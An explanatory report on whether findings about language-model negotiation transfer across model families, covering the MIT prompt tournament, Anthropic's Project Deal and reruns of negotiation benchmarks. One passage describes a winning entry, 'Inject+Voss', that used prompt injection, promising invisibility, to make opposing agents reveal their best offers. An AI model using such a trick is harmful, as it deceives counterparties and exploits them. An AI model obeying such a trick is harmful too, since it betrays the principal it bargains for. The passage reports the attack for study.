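# Do findings about language model behaviour hold across model families? Evidence from negotiation studies, and how to test it

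## Model families, negotiation games and four kinds of finding

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots and software agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers study the models' behaviour through experiments in which they set a task, change something about it and record what the model does. Many published claims about language models in general come from experiments on one model, or on several models from one company, and it is an open question each time whether another company's models would behave the same way. Negotiation experiments, in which two models bargain over a price or a contract, are a convenient way to test this because their outcomes are numbers that can be compared across models.

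### Families, tiers and generations

Developers train a language model in two stages, and companies differ in how they carry out each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, which gives it language and a good deal of knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour by giving it worked examples to imitate and by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that score highly with human judges or an automatic check.

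A *model family* is a set of models from one developer with related training data, architecture (the design of the network) and post-training. Examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen.

Within a family, a *capability tier* is a model's place in the developer's range at one time. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current models: Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), Opus 5.5 at $4, Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and Haiku 5.5 from $0.10. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the tiers differ mainly in how hard a problem they can handle reliably, and in price and speed, rather than specialising by subject. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar range, from Astra at the top through Sol and Terra to Luna. Researchers often reduce these ranges to three levels: flagship, mid-tier and baseline.

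A *generation* is a model's place in the sequence of its family's releases. OpenAI's Sol, for example, has had versions 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that its price halved after version 5.6 and then stayed the same. Old generations remain on sale for a long time. Google still offers Gemini 2.5 Pro beside Gemini 4 Argon, so "we tested Gemini" could refer to quite different models.

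Model names are an unreliable guide to how models are related. OpenAI's o3 has no "GPT" in its name but comes from the same developer as GPT-4.1. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same underlying model, with additional safeguards on Fable. Studies can also mix up tier and generation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and used a previous-generation model as the baseline in each family. The OpenAI flagship was GPT-5.2 and the baseline was GPT-4o-mini, which is both smaller and older, so a gap between them could come from size or generation.

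### A price negotiation in numbers

Suppose the most a buyer will pay for a used bicycle is 100, and the least the seller will accept is 60. These limits are their *reservation prices*, and each side knows only its own. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than walking away, and the difference of 40 is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. If they settle at 75, the buyer pays 25 less than the maximum and the seller gets 15 more than the minimum. The buyer's *surplus share* is therefore 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, and the seller's is 37.5%.

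With a buyer's limit *b*, a seller's minimum *s* and a price *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. An experimenter can compute the shares exactly because they wrote both reservation prices into the models' instructions, which nobody can do for two strangers haggling at a market.

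A deal is *irrational* if it loses money for one of the parties. At a price of 105, the buyer above pays 5 more than the bicycle is worth to it, and at 55 the seller loses 5. In Liang and Xu's experiment, baseline models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations despite having a written limit, against 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. Surplus shares are not meaningful for these deals (the buyer who pays 105 would have a share of −12.5%), so Bergemann and colleagues calculate them only for deals in which neither side loses.

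The *deal rate* is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. A high deal rate is good only when there is something to gain from a deal. If the buyer's limit were 50 and the seller's minimum 60, any price would make at least one of them lose money, so they should not agree. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately set up 200 of their 600 test cases this way. The deal rate also has to be considered together with the surplus share. In the bicycle example, a tough buyer that takes 80% of the surplus but closes only half its negotiations earns an average of 16 per negotiation, less than the 20 earned by a softer buyer that takes 50% and always closes.

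All of this is *single-issue* bargaining, where price is the only thing to settle and one side's gain is the other's loss. *Multi-issue* bargaining covers several terms, which the parties may value differently. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a pizza example in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*. Alice is very hungry and slightly prefers a thin crust, while Bob is less hungry and loves a thick one.

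Suppose there are eight slices, each worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and that a thin crust is worth 2 to Alice and a thick crust is worth 10 to Bob. If they split the slices evenly and bake a thin crust, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 4. If Alice takes six slices and Bob takes two and the thick crust, Alice gets 18 and Bob gets 12. Both do better in the second deal because each gives up something they care less about.

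A multi-issue negotiator thus has two tasks, making the total bigger and getting a large part of it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls these creating value and claiming value. The second pizza deal creates 30 out of a possible 34, or 88%. Zhu and colleagues gave a multi-issue job-offer exercise to 23 pairs of business students, who reached 87% of the maximum on average. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other, and a single-issue game tests only claiming.

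In *self-play*, two separate copies of the same model negotiate with each other, one in each role. Self-play shows how often the copies reach agreement, how much value they create together, and whether deals favour the buyer or the seller. It cannot show whether the model is a strong bargainer, because the model's share of the surplus, averaged over both roles, is always 50%. It can also mislead about how the model would perform against other opponents, since a different model may exploit one that cooperates well with itself.

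In *cross-play*, two different models negotiate with each other. The experimenter normally swaps their roles and averages the results, so that neither model benefits from having the easier role. The most thorough version is a *round robin*, in which every model plays every other in both roles. Bergemann and colleagues ran one with five models and included self-play, which gave 25 pairings of buyer and seller. Each pairing negotiated over 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

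Cross-play between two models from the same developer may differ from cross-play between models from different developers. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), deal rates were higher between models of the same family than between models of different families, except for GPT-4o-mini.

### Four kinds of finding

"The result held up on other models" can mean several things, because one experiment usually produces several results. Here is an invented study.

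A researcher has two models from one developer, one large and one small, haggle over used bicycles 400 times, swapping roles. In half of the negotiations the agents have a plain prompt, and in the other half they have a warm persona, with instructions to be friendly and show interest in the other side. With the plain prompt, 176 of 200 negotiations (88%) end in a deal, compared with 192 of 200 (96%) with the warm persona. The large model takes 58% of the surplus on average. The researcher then reads the transcripts of the failures. Of the 24 failures under the plain prompt, 20 were standoffs, with each side repeating its last offer until time ran out. Under the warm persona there were only 4 standoffs, and that drop accounts for all 16 extra deals.

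This study contains four findings of different kinds:

- A *level* is how much or how often something happens under given conditions: the models close 88% of deals.
- A *ranking* is an order among models: the large one beats the small one.
- A *method effect* is the change that something the experimenter does causes within the same models: the warm persona adds 8 percentage points to the deal rate.
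- An *explanation* is an account of why: warmth works by preventing standoffs.

Now two colleagues repeat the study, each with a large and a small model from a different developer.

| Finding | Original developer | Second developer | Third developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: deal rate with the plain prompt | 88% | 70% | 88% |
| Ranking: surplus share of the large model against the small one | 58% | 47% | 60% |
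| Method effect: deal rate with the warm persona | 96% (+8 points) | 78% (+8 points) | 88% (no change) |
| Explanation: main cause of failure with the plain prompt | Standoffs | Buyers who quit after the first offer | Offers in a format the software could not read |

A finding *transfers* if it also holds for models outside the set it was made on. With the second developer's models, only the method effect transfers. The deal rate is much lower, and the small model does better than its rival. The persona helps just as much as before, but now by keeping impatient buyers from leaving the negotiation. A firm that only wants more deals could still use the persona, but a researcher who had written that language models fail at bargaining because they get stuck would need to withdraw that claim.

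The third developer's models show the reverse pattern. Level and ranking hold, but the persona has no effect. This is consistent with the explanation, because if warmth works by preventing standoffs, it should make no difference to models that never get into one. A correct explanation can therefore hold even where the effect it explains is absent, and it helps predict where else the effect will fail.

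In the same table, the gap between 88% and 70% under an identical prompt is a *family effect*, a difference in outcome between families under the same method. The contrast between +8 points for one family and no change for another is an *interaction*, a method effect that differs between families.

The four kinds of finding also require different evidence. One batch of negotiations is enough to establish a level. Showing a method effect requires running the same models with and without the method. An explanation is the hardest to establish, since transcripts only suggest a cause. To test the standoff explanation, the researcher could have the software force a new offer whenever both sides repeat themselves, and see whether warmth still helps.

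A ranking such as "the large model beats the small one" describes two particular products, so it cannot itself transfer to another developer's models. The general pattern that bigger models bargain better might transfer, as might the order of the same two models against new opponents. The MERIT paper tested the general pattern and found that performance rose with size within the Gemini series, but no such pattern appeared across the tested models as a whole.

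Published work also has examples of the other kinds. Liang and Xu's overall deal rate of 98.9% is a level. Zhu and colleagues measured a method effect by giving models an add-on program that tracks the counterpart's preferences and plans each round. On the job-offer exercise, the program raised the value that two copies of Grok-3 created from 85% to 96% of the maximum, but it barely changed the result for GPT-5, which was already at 96%. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Agents in its experiments worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use that knowledge to make better offers. The final agreements mostly followed the opening offers.

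### Why bargaining suits the question

The first attraction of negotiation games is that they can be scored without anyone judging whether an answer was "helpful". The scorer only has to check whether a price lies between the two reservation prices. The design still needs some care, because in free conversation it is often unclear whether a remark like "I could see this going for 80" is an offer. Bergemann and colleagues therefore had their models make binding offers through a separate command, alongside ordinary messages. Liang and Xu let the models talk freely and used another model to extract the agreed terms.

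Bargaining also lets the experimenter change the opponent while holding everything else fixed, which an exam cannot do. Zhu and colleagues point out that bargaining has no fixed answer key for a model to have memorised in training, and that it gets harder as opponents improve. However, every outcome depends on both models, so a 60% share of the surplus describes how one model did against a particular opponent and may change with a new one.

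Agents already bargain for real money. Liang and Xu cite Walmart, which uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, without human intervention once it began. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some of the employees a weaker agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The first result is a ranking, and the second concerns a method effect. Both come from trades of people's real belongings, such as snowboards and bicycles, in a market where every agent was a Claude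 model.

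## Reading a study that used one model or one developer's models

Like Anthropic, other researchers have tested only one company's models. A competition at MIT ran more than 180,000 negotiations on a single small OpenAI model. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human bargainers with four language models, all from OpenAI. Both groups describe their results as facts about AI agents or LLMs in general. Whether this generalization is fair depends on what the researchers held fixed and how much the result relied on it.

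### A tournament of prompts

Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT held the competition with several colleagues in February 2025. As Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents, tested them in a practice area and entered them in a round robin. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, so each finalist completed 392 negotiations per exercise. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations in total.

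All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, at a temperature of 0.2, a low setting that makes the model's word choices less random. The organisers put the same opening above every entrant's text, instructing the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. Two agents in the same role and scenario therefore differed only in what their entrants had written.

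To find out which prompts worked, the organisers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, rate each one from 0 to 100 on two scales. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, and dominance meant firmness in pushing one's own interests. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and agreed well with the model. The organisers then fitted a regression:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

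Here β₁ is the change in the outcome that goes with one more point of warmth at the same level of dominance, and β₂ is the same for dominance. For the yes-or-no outcome of reaching a deal, they used a logistic version of the formula. The table gives the coefficients for what an agent earned, first over all its negotiations and then over only those that ended in a deal. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

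| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (dollars) | +0.12* | −0.12* | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Chair (dollars) | +0.06* | −0.02 | +0.06* | +0.08* |
| Employment (points) | +2.23* | −0.66* | +0.52 | +0.56* |
| Rental (points) | +4.52* | −1.79* | −0.33 | +0.20 |

In the rental exercise, an agent 50 points warmer than an equally dominant one earned on average 226 points more per negotiation, but about 90 points less in each negotiation that ended in a deal. Both can be true because warm agents closed more deals, as they did in all four exercises. Dominance had no significant link with closing deals. More dominant agents earned more in the chair exercise and more per deal in the employment contract exercise, but dominance had no clear link with earnings in the table or rental exercises. Warmth and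 dominance together accounted for at most 1% of the variation in earnings between negotiations, so these are weak tendencies.

They are also associations, because entrants chose how warm to make their prompts and the organisers did not assign warmth at random. People who write warm prompts may write better prompts in other ways too. One entry, called "Loser", read in full "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. An agent with that instruction makes coldness look harmful for reasons unrelated to warmth.

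MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release for the version in the journal PNAS, does not name the model used in the study. It describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to win by ruthless tactics, and reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. All of these agents were GPT-4o-mini, so the same model produced the insults, reacted badly to them and afterwards rated how satisfying the negotiation had been. A model from another developer might play a warm or rude negotiator just as well but not respond to warmth or rudeness from the other side.

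Neither MIT Sloan nor Walsh names GPT-4o-mini or mentions a test on a second model, though Walsh notes that OpenAI provided access to its models. When the organisers first wrote up the work in 2025, they did not list the choice of a single model as a limitation. The four limitations they listed were that the agents met only once, no humans took part, nobody searched systematically for tactics that work only on AI, and the analysis of the transcripts was partial.

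Two of the most successful entries depended on how the model behaves. The overall winner, "NegoMate", told its agent to reason through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before making offers. That instruction may add little to a model that already reasons at length before it answers. "Inject+Voss" came second in value claimed by using prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into treating an opponent's words as instructions. It asked the other side to list its next offers, including its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay invisible. In one negotiation over the chair, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss took the $120, but the trick gains nothing against a model that refuses to answer.

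### Four small models and a general claim

Shah and colleagues used a house sale for which records of human negotiations already existed. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. They ran 100 self-play negotiations with each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. In free conversation, the median human deal was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. The median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the lowest price the seller could accept. It was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

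The authors conclude from this and a second set of experiments that LLMs fix on the extremes of the bargaining range regardless of their leverage, and that more capable models do not negotiate better. They call these "fundamental limitations" of current LLMs.

The data are weakest on whether better models bargain differently. Three of the four models tested have "mini" in their names and the other is a "nano". The comparison includes no flagship, so the models differ little in quality and a trend would be hard to see. Self-play is also unsuited to this question, because it can show that a model favours buyers but not how well it bargains.

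The second set of experiments gave one or both sides a strong or weak position by varying the time pressure and the quality of their alternatives to a deal. The four models' results differed. When the prompts included details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano's median price in most scenarios was $235,000, the best possible for the seller, while GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000, the best possible for the buyer. Shah and colleagues comment that LLMs "collapse to extremes" when both sides are strong, but GPT-4.1-mini's median in that scenario was $230,000, the midpoint. When four models from one company differ this much, their average is a poor guide to another company's model.

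The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the model. Without the details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini's median fell to $225,000 in all six scenarios. In the scenario with a strong buyer, o4-mini's median fell from $235,000 to $225,000, the full width of the range.

GPT-4.1-nano's results are a partial exception to the claim about leverage. The paper fits each side's offers with an S-shaped curve, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. The stretch of fast concessions lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. The rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. It is near 1 when a negotiator makes its concessions in one short burst and near 0 when it concedes steadily. With details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's index was 0.71 in a strong position and 0.54 in a weak one, which looks like a response to leverage. Without them the pattern reversed,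 to 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak. I would not rely much on either pair of numbers, but they do not fit a model whose behaviour is unaffected by its position.

### A market of Claude agents

Anthropic assigned models to people at random in Project Deal, which the other two studies did not do. In two of the four parallel runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5. The study therefore varied capability tier within one family and one generation.

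People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed run and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but that difference was not statistically significant.

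People barely noticed the gap between Opus and Haiku. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Ratings of the fairness of individual deals were nearly identical. Whether people would also overlook the gap between two developers' agents depends on its size, which can't be measured in a market with only Claude agents.

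Anthropic also concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence on models and the evidence on instructions differ in quality. Participants chose their own instructions in an interview of under ten minutes, and those who asked for aggressive bargaining also wanted about $26 more for their goods on average. Their items sold for roughly $6 more, nearly all because of the higher asking prices. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in a market with 69 people. Anthropic calls the project a pilot and says it does not settle the question of prompting.

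The MIT competition used GPT and this study used Claude, but the two also differed in nearly everything else. The MIT entrants engineered their prompts to win a tournament, while Anthropic's staff mentioned a preference to an interviewer before trading snowboards with colleagues. Any of these differences could explain why prompts mattered in the MIT competition but not here, so the comparison doesn't show that the model family was responsible.

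### From one model to language models

Suppose a reader of the MIT results concludes that warmth helps language models negotiate. To get there, the reader has to accept five premises.

1. *Warmth itself produced the better results.* The competition supports this only indirectly, because entrants chose how warm to be. A firmer test would add the same friendly paragraph to a random half of the prompts.
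2. *The result does not depend on the settings.* The low temperature, the "clean slate" opening and the choice of scenarios may all have contributed. Curhan expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may stay at the table however rude the other is, as Walsh reports.
3. *The developer's other models respond in the same way.* The competition has no evidence on this, and the disagreements among OpenAI's small models in the house sale are a reason for caution.
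4. *Other developers' models respond in the same way.* None of the three studies tested this.
5. *Warmth also works on a different kind of counterpart.* A GPT-4o-mini agent only ever met other GPT-4o-mini agents. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus, though the goods in the two groups were not the same.

A reader who gives each of the five premises a 90% chance, assuming that those before it hold, should give all five together only 59% (0.9⁵). Running more negotiations reduces only part of this doubt. It makes the estimate for GPT-4o-mini more precise, but it is no substitute for testing a second model family. The section on analysing results gives the formula that explains why.

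The premise people most often leave unstated is that the finding also holds for other developers' models, and it has some support. All the large models learn from huge amounts of human writing, where courtesy tends to keep a conversation going, and warmth helps human negotiators as well as GPT-4o-mini. Other model families probably share the effect if it comes from pretraining, but the case is weaker if it comes from post-training, where developers may make different choices. For example, how readily an agent abandons a rude counterpart could well depend on whether its developer rewarded it for finishing tasks or for setting boundaries.

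The argument from a shared cause gives much less reason to expect prompt injection to work on other models. People would not fall for Inject+Voss's request, so there is no human parallel to support the finding. Developers also train their models to resist this kind of attack, with varying success. We can therefore have quite different degrees of confidence that two findings from the same tournament, on the same model, will hold for other models. I would bet that warmth helps most current models close deals, but not that the injection would work on most of them.

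### The case for using one model

Researchers have good reason to use the same model throughout a study. Every agent in the MIT competition ran on one model, so differences between agents had to come from the prompts or from chance. If entrants had chosen their own models, nobody could have told how much a winning agent's prompt contributed to its success.

One model is also enough for some conclusions. The exchange over the chair shows that a language model can give away its best offer to an opponent who asks for it, and this holds whatever models from other families do. One model can also refute a universal claim. GPT-4o-mini settled at the seller's minimum, so it is false that all language models split a surplus the way people do. One model is too few only for claims about most models, or about models in general.

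Some readers do not need a finding to hold across model families. A developer deciding which of its own models to offer as a shopping agent can learn a good deal from a market that uses only those models, and so can a firm that has already signed a contract with that developer. Even for these readers, the finding goes out of date as models are replaced. Since Project Deal, Anthropic has moved Opus and Haiku to version 5.5, so a shopper who uses Claude today gets neither of the models in that study.

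To isolate the effect of a prompt, a researcher has to hold the model fixed within each comparison, but can then repeat the whole comparison on a second model. Prompts are text, so the same 197 entries could be run on any other language model.

The organisers chose not to use a bigger model partly because of cost. Based on the token counts and prices they give, a thousand chair negotiations cost about $0.90 on GPT-4o-mini and $13 on the larger GPT-4o, and a thousand of the longer rental negotiations cost about $1.50 and $19. Even if all 180,098 negotiations had been as long as the rental ones, running them on GPT-4o would have cost around $3,500. The organisers also found that the rankings settled after about 200 negotiations per agent, roughly half the number each finalist played in an exercise. They could have run the other half on a different model with little loss of precision.

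The organisers' other main reason for choosing GPT-4o-mini was that it followed complicated prompts faithfully in pilot tests, especially at low temperatures, as did the agents that received the "clean slate" opening. This property suits a contest between prompt writers, but it biases claims about language models because the organisers picked a model on which prompts have a strong effect. A model that drifts back to its default manner after a few turns would probably show a smaller difference between warm and cold prompts, even if its counterparts responded to warmth just as favourably.

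### Questions to ask of any such study

- *Which models, exactly?* Look for the full names and versions in the methods section or the supplement, since a press release may leave them out. Check whether they include a flagship, and how old they are.
- *What happens if you put the model's name into the conclusion?* "Even GPT-4o-mini won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator" is a less exciting headline, and a more accurate one.
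- *What kind of finding is it?* A level, such as a deal rate or a price, can change with the prompt alone.
- *Who decided which agents got which treatment?* Random assignment by the experimenter is much better evidence than the choices of participants.
- *Where else did the model appear?* It may also have been the opponent, the judge of the outcome or the rater of the prompts. Each of these is another place where a different family could change the result.
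- *Did the models in the study agree with each other?* If close relatives differ in the direction of an effect, there is little reason to expect strangers to follow the average.
- *Why did the researchers choose this model?* Price is a fairly harmless reason. If they chose it because it responded well to the method, expect weaker effects elsewhere.
- *What would have to be true of other families for the result to hold there?* An author who can point to a cause that all large models share has a better case than one who only reports a large sample.
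- *Has anyone run it again on another developer's models?* A rerun on even one other family can reveal more than all the questions above.

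## Repeating published negotiation studies on other models

Researchers have rerun three well-known experiments on models that the original studies did not include. Two are negotiation benchmarks, and the third is a study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with the other or exploit them. Some findings held on every new model, and some reversed. Several changed when a different team ran the same model.

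### The original studies and their reruns

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Scoreable Games from an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties, each played by a copy of the model, have to settle five issues about a new sports complex, such as whether to build on land or water. The options combine into 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 turns of discussion, the company behind the complex proposes a final deal. The game counts as a success if the deal meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the company and one other party with a veto.

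The original study tested seven models from four developers on this basic game, but its results for the other games came from GPT-4 alone. Two student teams at the University of Amsterdam later reran it. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, ran ten games with each of ten models. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran 20 games with each of 14 models.

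*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) presents NegotiationArena, a set of three two-player games. In one, a buyer and a seller haggle over an object. In another, the ultimatum game, one player starts with $100 and both get nothing unless they agree how to split it. In the third, the players swap resources. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeats the games with models from late 2025.

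In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete strategies for a prisoner's dilemma game of 1,000 rounds. In each round, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies.

The researchers then simulated evolution among twelve players, four with each attitude. Each player plays all the others, using a random strategy that fits its attitude. The simulation copies one player, favouring those with more points, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all twelve share one attitude. If attitudes made no difference to success, each would take over in a third of the simulations. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*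 (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure on four newer models.

| Study | Original models | Models in the reruns | Kept the same | Changed besides the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoreable Games | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and 3, Mixtral | GPT-4o and 4o mini; various Llama, Qwen, Phi, Mistral and DeepSeek models | Parties, issues and scores | Repairs to the code, some of the prompts, number of games |
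| NegotiationArena | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and 2.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, 4.1 mini and 4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Games and prompts | How the anchoring test measures prices |
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompts, payoffs, population size | Which model turns strategies into code; 500 simulations per condition instead of 100 |

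### Levels: deal rates, prices and takeovers

The success rates in Scoreable Games replicated poorly, even with the same model. Llama 2 13B, an open model, succeeded in 57% of the original games. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues got 30% with the original code. After they repaired the code, the model finished only 12 of its 20 games and succeeded in one. In García and colleagues' rerun, 80% of Llama 2 13B's games broke down because it kept producing irrelevant text. Mixtral 8x7B's success rate fell from 65% in the original to 30% in the rerun with the original code.

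Much of the trouble came from formatting. Models in the benchmark must put their private reasoning and their public answer between separate markers. If the markers were missing, the software showed the other parties everything, including the private plans. García and colleagues counted this kind of mistake in 46% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers. The original method of detecting leaks flagged only 7%, because it uses a GPT model to check whether an answer reveals any scores, and a plan can reveal a lot without mentioning a score.

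Carrasco Pollo and colleagues fixed this leak and reran six of the weaker models. Qwen 2.5 7B's success rate fell from 65% to 44%, so some of its earlier deals may have depended on reading the other parties' notes. Phi-3.5-mini's rate rose from 10% to 35%. With about 20 games per model, either change could be chance. Still, a low score on the original software does not show that a small model is bad at bargaining. In García and colleagues' rerun, Qwen 2.5 1.5B failed 60% of its games partly because it marked its answers with asterisks instead of the required tags.

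The two teams also disagree about what counts as success. After both teams corrected errors in the original scoring, García and colleagues found 77 acceptable deals among the 720 in the basic game, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found 55.

The buyer's advantage reported in NegotiationArena reversed with other models. With a seller whose costs were 40 and a buyer willing to pay 60, the original models usually agreed on a price below 50, which favours the buyer. GPT-4 did especially well as the buyer, paying 41 on average and so taking 95% of the surplus. Ríos and colleagues varied the gap between the two limits in self-play with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the original gap of 20, sellers did better with both models. Buyers did better only when the gap reached about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini.

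The link between opening and final prices did persist. Bianchi and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 if higher opening prices always go with higher final prices and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.72 for GPT-4 and, in the rerun, 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, barely affected Gemini's correlation but increased Claude's from 0.71 at the lowest setting to 0.90 at the highest tested. That increase is larger than the difference between Claude and Gemini at the standard setting.

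The prisoner's dilemma results were the most stable. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative players took over more often than neutral or aggressive ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 4 of 6 in the original study. However, neutral players behave almost exactly like cooperative ones in this game, so the results for aggressive players are more informative. Aggressive players took over in fewer than a third of the simulations (2% to 27%) in all 18 combinations, old and new.

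### Rankings: which model does best

GPT-4 ranked first in both original negotiation studies. The reruns mostly used other models, so they provide little evidence about whether the original rankings were right, but they do show how much rankings depend on the game.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three models on all the games in the original benchmark. On the basic game, Mistral-Small scored 80% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 85%. On the benchmark's Game 3, Mistral-Small failed all 20 attempts, while Qwen succeeded in 80% of its attempts and GPT-4o mini in 55%. The team concludes that the benchmark does not support objective comparisons between models. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Qwen beat GPT-4o mini on every game. A large gap between two models can persist across games, but when models score similarly on one game, their order is weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

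The reruns also differ on how open-weight models, whose developers publish them for download, compare with closed ones. The original study found that open models were slightly behind the best closed ones. García and colleagues found the same pattern, with their best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeding in 70% of games and GPT-4o mini in 80%. In the other rerun, two open DeepSeek models that had learned to reason at length reached 90% and 95%, well ahead of GPT-4o at 75%, so a single release can make a general claim about open and closed models out of date.

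With newer models, the player who starts with the money in NegotiationArena's ultimatum game still does better, sometimes by more than in the original study. That player kept an average of about $50 to $71 across the original pairings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83 against GPT-4.1 mini. Ríos and colleagues conclude that newer models have settled into distinct strategies instead of converging on one rational way to bargain. Payoffs do differ a lot, even between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which share a developer and a generation. This is evidence of differences between individual models, but it doesn't show differences between developers.

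Zúñiga Bolívar makes the stronger claim that the developer is the best predictor of how a population evolves. The fairest test uses the plain prompt with equal numbers of each attitude. In that test, aggressive players took over in 14% of simulations for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in about 2% for each of the other three models. One of those three was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini 3.1 Pro differed about as much from another Google model as from other developers' models. The most striking contrast in the paper, 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash against 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares results from two different prompts. With the prompt that gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its 65%, the figure for Claude was 32%. That is still a big difference, but the paper notes that the two Google models are sometimes further apart than models from different developers.

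### Method effects: prompts, greedy parties and noise

Abdelnabi and colleagues found that agents did better when prompted to follow a series of reasoning steps, such as working out what the other parties want. Both student teams tested this on GPT-4o mini. In García and colleagues' rerun, the success rate rose from 30% without the steps to 70% with all of them, while in the other rerun it fell from 65% to 60%. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 80% to 95% of the time with each of the 16 combinations of steps.

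Both tests used the same model, so a difference in model family cannot explain the disagreement. Not all of the original prompts were published, and each team had to reconstruct some of them, which may explain it. Chance could also explain it. If the steps made no difference, a gap as large as 3 successes in 10 against 7 in 10 would still occur about 18% of the time.

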